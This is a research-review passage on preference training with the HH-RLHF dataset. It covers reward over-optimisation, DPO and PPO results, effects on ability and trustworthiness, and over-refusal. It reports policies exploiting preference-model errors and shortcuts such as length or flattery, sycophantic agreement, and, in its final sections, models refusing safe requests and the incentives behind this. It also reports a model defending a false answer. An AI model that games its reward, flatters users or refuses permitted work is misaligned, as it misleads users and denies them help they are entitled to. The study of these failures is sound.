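The KL part of this limit is the same square-root relation, applied to true quality. The other part comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies and contain no information about any others. No method can do better than find the best suitable reply among those 2M, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log n) above average.

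This limit grows very slowly with the amount of data. It is 5.0 standard deviations for the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF, with p set to 1, and ten times as much data would raise it only to 5.5. The KL limit should grow just as slowly, since ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

The researchers tested this prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and preference models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each preference model, they generated up to 8,192 replies to a prompt, kept the one with the highest score, and found the number of replies at which the gold score peaked. With the smallest preference model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%. The slow growth persisted when random noise changed about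 a third of the labels.

The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. With the smallest preference model, plain log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Aouad and colleagues selected from ready-made replies without training a policy, and no people judged the results.

The proof assumes that developers choose which replies to compare without knowing anything about the replies' quality. This is roughly true of a fixed dataset but not of fresh comparisons, because earlier judgements shape the policy that writes the next replies. The proof therefore doesn't rule out faster progress with fresh data.

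### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate preference model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred replies from models trained with DPO and similar methods to those in the dataset. The curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a simple quadratic.

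Correcting for length, one of the easiest features to exploit, changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and those with a tighter KL limit, relied more on length.

Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO could reach by optimising a preference model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss. DPO therefore can't avoid the problem, because it can reach any policy that PPO can reach by exploiting an error in the preference model.

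### Testing new replies without new human judgements

PPO and iterative DPO both train on the policy's new replies, using a preference model's scores in place of new human comparisons. Most "online" training experiments use this approach, so they don't show what new human comparisons would add.

Tang and colleagues tested this by training policies with IPO, a close relative of DPO, either on stored pairs of replies or on new pairs that the policy wrote and a preference model labelled. In each comparison, the loss function was the same and all the labels ultimately came from the same fixed dataset. Both kinds of policy improved and then got worse as KL divergence increased. But the policies trained on new replies were generally better at the same KL divergence, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for Anthropic's helpfulness data and smaller for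 its harmlessness data.

The researchers thought wider coverage might explain the advantage, since a changing policy produces more varied replies. To test this, they saved every pair from the new-reply runs, shuffled them, and trained other policies on them as a fixed dataset. These policies saw the same examples in a different order, but on most of the datasets they did little better than policies trained on the original pairs. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the replies only needed to come from a policy reasonably close to the current one.

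Training on pairs written by a strong finished policy did not close the gap either, and improved the starting policy only slightly. Replacing the stored replies with ones from a model close to the starting policy did help. HH-RLHF is a poor match for newer starting policies because its replies came from Anthropic's 2022 models.

Tang and colleagues also found that policies that ranked replies more accurately did not necessarily write better ones. Policies trained on stored pairs ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while those trained on new replies ranked fewer than 50% correctly but wrote better replies. A developer who compares DPO policies only by their accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs could therefore choose the wrong one.

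Two features of this experiment limit what it shows about current chatbots. The policies in the main runs had only 770 million parameters, although the gap remained with larger policies. The judge was a preference model trained on the same kind of data, so the results may not match what people would prefer.

Xu and colleagues' results on HH-RLHF are more mixed. A public preference model scored iterative DPO above ordinary DPO, but GPT-4's evaluations showed little difference between them. Each method's replies beat the dataset's chosen replies in 55% of comparisons, and iterative DPO lost slightly more often, at 27% compared with 24% for ordinary DPO.

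On the SafeRLHF dataset, iterative DPO, which trains on new replies, produced a much safer but less helpful policy than ordinary DPO. With ordinary DPO, 72% of replies were safe and the helpfulness score was −1.62. After four rounds of iterative DPO, 99.9% were safe and the helpfulness score was −2.96. PPO from the same starting model reached 99.6% safe replies with a helpfulness score of 4.47.

### Testing fresh human comparisons

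Anthropic's controlled test is better evidence about fresh human judgements because it used PPO throughout. One preference model was trained on a mixture of older and newer comparisons, and the other on an equal number of comparisons from the initial model. Both policies learned from their own new replies, and the main difference was their preference models' training data. At several points during training, crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

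This test held the amount of data and the training settings constant because an earlier comparison had not. In that comparison, the weekly-updated models beat models trained on static data, but they also had about 20% more data and better training settings.

Several explanations remain possible. A third of the mixture consisted of replies selected by a preference model rather than replies from the weekly policies, and worker quality probably improved over time. The policies also trained on different prompts, because Anthropic took the human-written prompts from each set of comparisons separately, and those from the later conversations may have been better for training. A cleaner test would use the same prompts and workers for both policies and vary only the replies that people compared.

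The experiment also covered only helpfulness. Anthropic collected no new red-teaming comparisons, although its policies' harmlessness scores had already reached the top of the range in the data.

Fresh comparisons can also become narrow, because reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied and people may see many versions of the same answer. Anthropic partly avoided this by having workers talk to several versions of the policy at once.

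### Getting more from fixed data

Better methods can reduce the damage from over-optimisation without new comparisons, for example by making the preference model ignore misleading features. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) call features such as length, an agreeable tone or flattery "shortcuts" when they happen to correlate with people's choices. Their method penalises scores that correlate with these features and adjusts the loss according to how much two replies differ in them. The resulting preference models were more accurate on unfamiliar data, and policies trained with them relied less on shortcuts. But developers have to know which shortcuts to look for, and a policy may find others.

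Developers can also lower scores that have little evidence behind them. They can train several preference models and lower a reply's score when the models disagree, or subtract an estimate of the score's uncertainty. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods reduced over-optimisation. According to the title of one of these studies, groups of preference models "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Aouad and colleagues also cite a proof that, if the data cover the right kinds of replies, a policy trained on scores lowered in this way can succeed where one trained on ordinary scores fails.

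Caution keeps the policy close to replies people have already judged, but it can't show whether an unfamiliar reply is better. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes limited coverage and a mismatch between the data and the desired policy as fundamental challenges of learning from any fixed dataset. In small simulations, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) found that the best results required new interaction when the starting policy was far from the best one. Fixed data may therefore be enough to modestly improve a model similar to Anthropic's, but it is a weaker basis for training a policy that already writes much better replies.

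### What fresh comparisons cannot repair

New comparisons correct a preference model's wrong predictions of what its raters would choose, but not the raters' own errors. If raters prefer confident answers to accurate ones, training on more of their comparisons will make the preference model match that preference more closely. Bai and colleagues warn that once a language model's errors become subtle enough, human feedback will no longer penalise them properly.

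Experiments with gold models can't measure the effect of raters' mistakes, because they treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition. When new replies or more data help in those experiments, they bring the policy closer to what the gold model scores highly. With human raters, they would also bring the policy closer to the raters' mistakes. Correcting those mistakes requires different raters, better tools for checking replies, or evidence that doesn't depend on the raters' preferences.

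## What the training measurably improves and what it worsens

Crowdworkers clearly preferred Anthropic's trained models to the model that training started from. Results on tests with known answers are more mixed, and depend heavily on the model's size and on whether it was first trained to imitate the dataset's chosen replies.

### What crowdworkers preferred

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, workers compared the initial model, which imitates the effect of the 14-conversation prompt, with policies trained on the static data and policies trained on the weekly refreshed data. The researchers excluded choices where the worker was unsure.

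Workers preferred the policies trained on static data to the prompted model, and clearly preferred the policies trained on refreshed data to both. Preference training improved even models more than fifty times smaller than the largest one. Bai and colleagues report that it improved helpfulness and harmlessness far more than making the model larger did.

On ordinary requests, workers preferred a policy trained only to be helpful over one also trained to be harmless, but the helpful-only policy was far easier to provoke into harmful replies.

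When the prompted model wrote 64 replies to each message and a preference model picked the best, workers much preferred the chosen reply to a single reply from the prompted model. The final policies did about as well or better while writing only one reply per message. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different data and settings.

### The contest with professional writers

Anthropic also hired freelance writers to write conversations in which an assistant gives near-ideal replies. The researchers removed the last reply from each conversation and had their two best policies write 17 replacements each. They kept the one that a preference model ranked in the middle, so the test covered typical replies.

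Crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless policy's responses to the writers' responses 56% of the time, and those of the policy trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 56% is a lead of about a quarter of a point and 51% is practically a tie. The two policies ranked in the opposite order in the main contests. Bai and colleagues attribute the reversal to the writers' prompts, which differed from crowdworkers' usual conversations.

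The researchers also called many of these prompts "softball questions". One asked for everything the assistant knew about fracking. The human writer began their answer by admitting that they didn't know exactly how it works, so the policy's longer answer may simply have been better. In a conversation about the origin of the word "gaol", the policy made small mistakes that most readers would need a reference book to catch. The researchers could easily write harder questions. When they asked the policy whether five is greater than seven, it said yes and then defended the answer.

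In the contest, crowdworkers found the policy's replies to easy, open-ended questions about as good as those of paid writers. This doesn't establish that the policy was as useful as a human assistant, and Bai and colleagues expected that it was not.

### How the models stood up to attack

Ganguli and colleagues tested harmlessness under pressure. Their red-teaming workers attacked models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters without knowing which one they were talking to. Each size came in four versions:

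- a plain model with one example conversation in its prompt
- a model with the full prompt of 14 conversations
- a prompted model that wrote 16 replies and showed the two that a preference model ranked least harmful
- a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

The researchers scored each conversation by the lowest harmlessness score the preference model gave any reply. On this measure, larger reinforcement learning policies were harder to attack, while the other versions showed no trend with size. The version that selected among 16 replies was the hardest to attack, though often because it gave evasive answers. The reinforcement learning policy with 52 billion parameters matched that version's score.

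The model with the full prompt was not clearly better protected than the plain model. This surprised the researchers, because the same prompt had made replies less toxic in their earlier tests. Those tests used a fixed list of sentences to complete, and a person who keeps trying new approaches is harder to defend against.

The trend with size is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reinforcement learning policies were trained to raise the same score used to evaluate them. The workers' own ratings of how well their attacks succeeded showed no clear trend with size. Those ratings are noisy because raters agreed little about what counts as success, so they don't rule out a real improvement. By both measures, every version still produced some harmful conversations.

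### Effects on general ability

Bai and colleagues used seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading to check whether training a model to be agreeable and safe makes it less capable, as many researchers had feared. When the models answered without worked examples, training lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, except on a trivia test, where the large models did not improve. When the prompt included worked examples, the large models did about as well as before training.

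The paper calls the loss in small models an "alignment tax" and finds it below roughly 10 billion parameters. Size may not be the only cause. The comparisons were between replies written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models learned from scores for replies unlike their own.

The effect on programming was similar. The researchers took models that had been trained further on Python code and gave them the usual preference training, using data that contained almost no code. On a test that runs each solution to check whether it works, small models got worse and large ones got modestly better.

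Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide an independent check in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model already trained on other data to follow instructions, on HH-RLHF. The table gives their scores, where higher is better. To compare DPO and PPO fairly, they also trained with each method on the same subset of 60,908 comparisons.

| Ability | Before | DPO, 158,530 comparisons | DPO, 60,908 comparisons | PPO, 60,908 comparisons |
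|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 54.7 | 55.2 | 54.9 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 46.0 | 47.6 | 48.6 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 43.6 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 65.6 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Following instructions | 44.2 | 45.4 | 46.6 | 47.0 |

Only the truthfulness score changed much. DPO on the full dataset lowered reasoning and coding scores by one or two points, while PPO slightly raised both. Ivison and colleagues noticed that models trained with PPO were much more likely to write out their working on maths problems, which may explain the difference in reasoning.

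HH-RLHF narrowly gave the best average result of the human-labelled datasets in the study, raising the average score across all abilities from 56.8 to 58.1. HelpSteer, also human-labelled, reached 58.0 with only 9,270 comparisons. UltraFeedback, in which a language model rates each reply separately on several qualities, reached 61.0 with 60,908 comparisons.

### How much prompting achieves alone

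The crowdworker comparisons partly account for the effect of prompting, because the baseline model behaved as if it had been given a prompt. Preference training improved replies more than that prompt did, but a better prompt might have closed some of the gap.

On two tests, examples in the prompt helped more than the training did. Anthropic's base code model, given a couple of coding examples, wrote correct programs slightly more often than the policy trained with reinforcement learning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Bai and colleagues found that 50 worked examples raised the score of a model without preference training, and that preference training produced a bit less than half of that gain.

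Later work supports the idea that prompting can achieve a lot. In *RIDE* (2025), a base version of the open model Mistral-7B, given carefully chosen example conversations in its prompt, outscored Mistral's own instruction-trained version on all three datasets tested.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of the change from a base model to a chat model is a matter of style. A language model processes text through many layers, and a final layer turns the result into probabilities for the next word. The researchers took the base version of Llama 2, froze everything except that final layer, and trained the layer to imitate the word choices of the finished chat model. The altered model could learn to prefer different words, but it could not learn new ways of combining information from the text. The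 results for the seven-billion-parameter model were:

| Version of the model | School maths problems solved | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | True and informative answers on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4% | 66% | 34% |
| Base model with example conversations in the prompt | 5% | 7% | 41% |
| Base model with a new final layer | 14% | 0% | 66% |
| Finished chat model | 23% | 0% | 68% |

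Changing word choice was enough to make the model as safe as the chat model on this test. Across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, it also produced most of the gain in truthfulness and somewhat more than half of the gain in maths. Some of the maths gain came from laying out the steps. On a question about the cost of pastries, the altered model laid out its steps as the chat model did but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894, while the chat model got the correct total of $694.

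The safety test used a fixed list of harmful requests, which probably makes shallow changes look more effective than they are. Prompting alone cut unsafe replies to 7% on that list, but Ganguli and colleagues' prompt gave no clear protection against people who could adapt their attacks. Llama 2's chat training also included much more than preference comparisons, so the table shows the effect of the whole process of turning a base model into an assistant.

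Two 2026 papers reach similar conclusions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) had a small chat model supply single words whenever a 70-billion-parameter base model was uncertain about the next word. Most of these words came early in the reply, and they were enough to give the large model the narrow range of outputs typical of trained assistants. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measured how long a program must be to get good performance from a model at maths, translation and following instructions. The program could take megabytes or gigabytes for models trained only to predict text, but less than a kilobyte was enough after further training. This suggests that the base model already has the ability and later training makes it easy to access.

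But training also changes more than style. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) asked models to predict what people would do in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. Base models predicted better than their trained counterparts in all 23 model families. They did better about five times as often even when both received identical plain text, so prompt format can't explain the result. The trained models did better only in some settings, including the first round of those games, before the players had a history to respond to. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found a similar loss in how well models match human behaviour. The average effect was small, but it appeared across model families and grew in newer generations of the Qwen models.

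None of these later studies isolates HH-RLHF, and most current assistants go through several kinds of training. Together, the studies make it likely that much of what users notice in a trained assistant comes from using the base model's existing abilities more reliably, but they don't show that training changes nothing else.

### Five tests of trustworthiness

Li and colleagues directly tested what training on HH-RLHF does to four small open models: Pythia with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. They first trained each model to imitate the dataset's chosen replies, then applied PPO or DPO. The changes below are relative to the models before this training, averaged over all four models and both algorithms.

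| Quality | What the test measured | Average change | When most of it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognising that an act is wrong | 31% better | Imitation, then further gains |
| Toxicity | The most toxic of five continuations of a sentence | Negligible | Small rise, then small fall |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with a biased statement | 150% worse | Imitation |
| Truthfulness | Picking the true answer on TruthfulQA | 25% worse | Imitation |
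| Privacy | Revealing information the user asked it to protect | 12% worse | PPO or DPO |

The only clear improvement was in ethics. Before training, the models failed to recognise 56.8% of 983 wrong acts as wrong. This fell to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. But the models' rate of agreement with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups rose from under 40% to over 80%.

These two results may have a common cause. In the ethics test, the model had to say whether each act went against human morality, and every act was wrong, so "yes" was always the right answer. In the stereotype test, "yes" was always wrong. A model that had merely learned to say yes more often would do better on the first test and worse on the second. The ethics test included no innocent acts, so it couldn't show whether the models had learned to tell right from wrong.

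Li and colleagues hypothesize that their stereotype results arise because the helpfulness data makes models more inclined to agree with users, a tendency known as sycophancy. They did not test this by training on the harmlessness data alone.

In the privacy test, a user gives the model a piece of personal information, stresses that it must stay private, and then asks for it. The same user supplies and requests the information, so a model that complies may mostly be putting a later instruction above an earlier one. That would still be a problem for an assistant that must keep a secret from someone, but the test doesn't show models leaking one person's data to another.

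Li and colleagues looked for the training examples responsible for the harm by estimating, without retraining the model, how much each example pushed it towards a given change. Some examples with high estimates were plausible causes, such as a chosen reply that said some stereotypes are "well-founded" before discussing whether blonde people are stupid. Confirming the estimates would require removing the suspect examples, training the model again and checking whether the harm disappeared. The researchers propose this kind of pruning as a use for their method.

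They also expect larger models to behave the same way, because earlier work found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. But they tested no models above seven billion parameters, and Anthropic's larger models showed the opposite effect on truthfulness.

### Why truthfulness rose in one study and fell in another

Both studies used HH-RLHF and TruthfulQA. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on the static data made their large models more truthful, while Li and colleagues found that it made small models less truthful. Anthropic's largest model had 52 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as the largest that Li and colleagues used. Anthropic also skipped the step of imitating the chosen replies, unlike Li and colleagues.

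Bai and colleagues trained models of many sizes in the same way and found that truthfulness improved more in larger models. The small models did not improve, even though they had also skipped the imitation step. This is consistent with their finding that models below about 10 billion parameters lost general ability.

The only direct evidence about imitation comes from Li and colleagues' small models, where most of the drop came at that step. Neither team trained a large model to imitate the chosen replies. It is therefore a conjecture, though a reasonable one, that Anthropic's models would have gained less if they had gone through that step.

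The results from Ivison and colleagues fit both explanations. Before DPO, their 13-billion-parameter model had been trained to imitate other, mostly better data, never the chosen replies in HH-RLHF. DPO on HH-RLHF then raised its truthfulness score from 56.6 to 65.6. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on UltraFeedback, its score also rose, from 59.2 to 71.4. So a model doesn't have to be huge to become more truthful through preference training, although Llama 3 is a much stronger starting point than Llama-7B and UltraFeedback is a different dataset.

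Some of the measured drop could come from the test's format rather than a greater tendency to state falsehoods. Li and colleagues listed four or five answers and asked the model to choose one. Bai and colleagues found on other tests that listing the options tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

Bai and colleagues presume that the large models improved because they told workers that lying isn't helpful. They could not check this because they did not collect a second dataset without that instruction.

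### Bias that survives the training

When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had models complete sentences about people of various races and religions, the trained policies wrote more positively about every group. It was less clear whether the differences between groups had shrunk, so the more positive tone doesn't show that the models became fairer. The software that rated the sentences was also unreliable. It gave a score near zero to a neutral description of an atheist as a sceptic who derives ethical values from reason.

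A second test, using questions designed to draw out prejudice, showed little bias in any of the models, including those without preference training. The researchers took this as a sign that the test was too weak.

The clearest result is that the trained policy's associations between gender and occupation closely tracked those of the model it started from. If the starting model linked an occupation with men, so did the policy. The researchers tested this by giving the models unfinished sentences such as "For work, the lady is a" and measuring the probabilities of 76 occupations after 12 pairs of words for women and men.

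The policy's overall bias score was higher, for a reason that has little to do with gender. Reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on fewer outputs, which exaggerates any leaning the model already has. Bai and colleagues could reproduce the higher score by setting the starting model's temperature to 0.6, which sharpens its probabilities. At that temperature, a 2-to-1 leaning becomes about 3.2 to 1, because 2 raised to the power 1/0.6 is about 3.2.

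The preference model may explain why training did not change these associations. In a related test, it scored sentences such as "The CEO was a lady" and "The CEO was a gentleman" about the same. The scores varied no more between male and female terms than among terms for the same gender. When two words get the same score, training does not push the policy to change how often it uses each. Bai and colleagues left open whether the limitation comes from the method or from their data.

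### What a "win rate on HH-RLHF" measures

Papers that use HH-RLHF today seldom report tests like these. Most report a win rate instead. The trained policy answers prompts from the dataset, and another model, rather than a person, judges how often its answers beat some reference.

A policy's win rate depends on which replies it is compared against. Rafailov et al. and Xu et al. use the dataset's chosen replies, which are easy to beat, especially in the harmlessness part. Afzali et al. compare each policy with a version of itself trained only to imitate chosen replies. A policy that wins 70% of the time against one reference may win far less often against the other, so readers can't compare win rates across papers that use different references.

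The win rate depends even more on the judge. Afzali and colleagues use a public reward model as the judge and call their measure "gold reward accuracy". On this measure, labels from a model with only 125 million parameters produced better policies than the full set of human labels, as long as the labels the small model was confident about got more weight. The small model may have filtered out careless human choices, but the win rate would also rise if it kept only the simplest patterns in those choices and the judge happened to reward the same patterns.

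*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examined what such judges respond to. Four language models rated replies overall and on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. The overall rating correlated almost perfectly with style (0.999), and less strongly with correctness (0.88) and safety (0.73).

They then deliberately damaged a strong model's replies. Making one important fact in each reply wrong lowered the model's score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the sarcasm spoiled the whole reply and the error only one statement in it. Still, few people would want an assistant chosen by a judge that penalizes sarcasm so much more than factual errors.

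Judges of this kind agree fairly well with people. The study's automated test had a correlation of 0.81 with votes on Chatbot Arena, the public site now called LMArena, but only 0.40 and 0.51 with two sets of questions that have known answers. Human voters also reward style, so even a model that imitates them accurately will reward it.

When Feuer and colleagues added a round of DPO on UltraFeedback to an eight-billion-parameter model, its win rate with the automated judge rose from 18.0% to 40.8%. Its other scores changed much less, so the win rate alone would exaggerate the improvement. Safety rose from 43.9 to 48.9, instruction following rose by about two points, which is within the margin of error, and world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8.

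Longer training can raise some scores while lowering others. Ivison and colleagues found that as PPO training continued, scores kept rising on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as the judge, but fell on school maths problems and on instructions that a program can check.

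## Why training for harmlessness produces needless refusals

The two parts of HH-RLHF often reward opposite behaviour. In the helpfulness part, workers tended to prefer replies that addressed the request, while in the harmlessness part, many of the chosen replies avoided it. Models trained on both can refuse or deflect requests that are safe to answer, which researchers call over-refusal.

### Opposite lessons in one dataset

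*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measured the conflict by training preference models on different mixtures of the two parts, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so only the proportions varied. Models trained on only one part scored far below chance on the other.

A model that scores so far below chance must have learned a rule that is right in one part of the data and wrong in the other, such as "prefer the reply that answers the question". The effect varies between experiments. The model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained only on harmlessness data fell to chance on helpfulness, but not below it.

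Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons may first classify the request and then apply the matching standard. Larger models seem to do this better. The researchers multiplied the loss on harmlessness comparisons by up to ten. At a weight of ten, these comparisons counted for four to five times as much in total as the more numerous helpfulness comparisons. Raising the weight from one to ten lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion).

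Training a preference model on two kinds of data doesn't always make it worse at judging either. When the researchers mixed their data with Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries, large preference models judged each kind as well as models trained on that kind alone.

### Why a flat refusal scores so well

Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question. They recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Policy scores on red-teaming prompts had reached the upper end of the scores in the comparison data, while those on helpfulness prompts were still in the ordinary range.

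Harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness because "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, so the policy only has to recognise that a request is harmful. A good score on a helpfulness prompt requires some knowledge of the subject and a clear explanation.

A model that is unsure whether a request is harmful will then refuse some safe requests too. In a simplified example, refusing a harmful request scores three points more than answering it, and refusing a safe one scores one point less. If a request has probability p of being harmful, refusing gives the higher average score when 3p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 25%. A policy that maximised this score would refuse a request that was 70% likely to be safe. Bai and colleagues mention that developers might want to penalise bad behaviour more heavily, to improve a model's worst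 replies. If the advantage of refusing harmful requests rose to nine points, the threshold would fall to 10%.

More comparisons of the same kind would not help much. If workers consider a refusal the least harmful reply, a policy that already refuses has little left to learn from them. Bai and colleagues instead wanted a "hostage negotiator", their term for a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it.

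HH-RLHF has few examples of good refusals because red-teaming workers steered conversations towards the worse reply. Models could therefore learn from the data what to avoid, but little about what to do instead. Anthropic partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This changes how often the policy is trained on each skill but adds no examples of good refusals.

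### What models trained on the dataset refused

Chehbouni and colleagues tested the effect on three small, older base models, which they chose because the models had not had extensive safety training. They trained each model on three versions of the data: the helpfulness part alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset without any comparison whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms. In each case, they first trained the model to imitate the chosen replies and then trained it with DPO.

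The researchers then used XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution. Some of its prompts are unsafe, and others only sound unsafe, like a question about how to kill a computer process. Each model answered every prompt 25 times. The table shows the share of answers that counted as refusals.

| Base model | Prompts | Helpfulness part only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
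| GPT-2 large | Safe | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Unsafe | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Safe | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Unsafe | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Safe | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| OPT 2.7B | Unsafe | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Adding the harmlessness data made the models refuse many more unsafe prompts, as Anthropic intended, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. These results compare models trained on different data, so they don't show how often each base model refused before this training.

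To test whether mentioning particular groups triggered refusals, the researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 XSTest prompts related to discrimination. GPT-2 large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the safe prompts that named African Americans and 88% of those that named Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Words like "young" and "older" are more common in the helpfulness part of the dataset, which supports the idea that the model had learned to associate some groups with harm. However, the prompts all concerned discrimination, so these refusal rates may not apply to ordinary requests that mention the same groups.

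Removing the comparisons with identity terms, which made up only about 4% of the data, lowered refusals of safe prompts for almost every group, but it also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts in all three models. The gap between the two refusal rates stayed about the same for GPT-2 and OPT and shrank for Pythia. The filter seems to have made the models refuse less overall without making them much better at distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones.

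The refusal rates are uncertain because a program counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I am a computer program". It would count "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking" as a refusal, and the trained models often wrote replies like that. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset, and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness part. Some of the apparent gain in safety is therefore confusion, which the models could have copied from the many chosen replies in which Anthropic's initial model failed to understand the question. A confused apology is about as useless as a refusal to a user with a safe request, so this problem weakens the evidence of improved safety more than the evidence of lost helpfulness.

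The experiment also can't separate the effect of imitating the chosen replies from the effect of DPO. Larger preference models handled the conflict much better in Anthropic's tests, so the trade-off is probably worse in small models than in large ones.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers that cite Anthropic's work and found that half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness or an "alignment tax", presenting it as a result of making models safer. They argue that it often results from oversimplified goals or poor data instead. They accept that the two aims sometimes conflict, since a purely helpful model would give someone instructions for a murder and a harmless one would not. But refusing a safe question because it names an ethnic group does not make anyone safer.

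The trade-off also appears in models with little connection to HH-RLHF. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most models refuse too much after safety training. The paper tested recent reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. SafeChain, an existing training method, reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. R2D, another method, blocked most harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones. The paper's own method, which has the model decide whether a request is safe before it starts reasoning, achieved a better balance on every model tested, but in some settings it still refused a noticeable share of harmless requests.

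The number of safe requests a model must refuse in order to catch most unsafe ones depends on how well it tells the two apart. Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above some threshold, and that the scores of safe and unsafe requests follow two bell curves of equal width. The refusal rates in the audit then imply that the centres of the curves were only 0.7 to 1 standard deviations apart. If they were 1 standard deviation apart, a model that refused 95% of unsafe requests would also refuse 74% of safe ones. If they were 4 standard deviations apart, it would refuse only 0.9% of safe ones.

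If a model sometimes misjudges requests, changing how readily it refuses trades harmful answers against needless refusals. This trade-off is smaller when the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and better data and larger models can improve that ability. Some requests will remain ambiguous even then, because a nurse and a poisoner can ask about dangerous drug combinations in exactly the same words.

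Some recent results suggest that safety training can cause very few needless refusals. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) tested the open model Mistral-7B and a safety-trained model on 913 harmless prompts from an over-refusal benchmark. Mistral-7B refused about 12 prompts (1.33%) and the safety-trained model about 17 (1.86%), a difference that could easily be chance. The program that counted refusals looked for standard refusal phrases at the start of each reply, so it could have missed refusals with unusual wording.

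### A separate score for harm

One remedy is to stop combining helpfulness and harmlessness in a single score. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), workers first labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Unlike the labels in HH-RLHF, these can record that both replies were harmful, or that the more harmful reply was also the more helpful one.

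The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary preference model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a "cost model", which gives more harmful replies a higher cost, C. Its loss for each pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log sigmoid(s₁ × C(reply 1)) − log sigmoid(s₂ × C(reply 2))

where s is +1 for a reply that workers labelled unsafe and −1 for one they labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push unsafe replies above zero and safe replies below it, so zero becomes a boundary between safe and unsafe. Ordinary preference scores have no such boundary.

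PPO then maximises the helpfulness score while keeping the average cost below a limit. The algorithm multiplies the cost by a weight, λ (lambda), and subtracts the result from the helpfulness score. λ rises when the average cost is too high, so the policy learns to be safer, and falls when the policy meets the limit, so helpfulness counts for more. This reduces the incentive that produced Anthropic's therapy recommendations, because a policy that is already safe enough gains less by becoming more cautious.

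Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an open model trained to follow instructions, in three rounds with new comparisons each time. Workers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% after the last round. Elo ratings based on human judgments rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which means people would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

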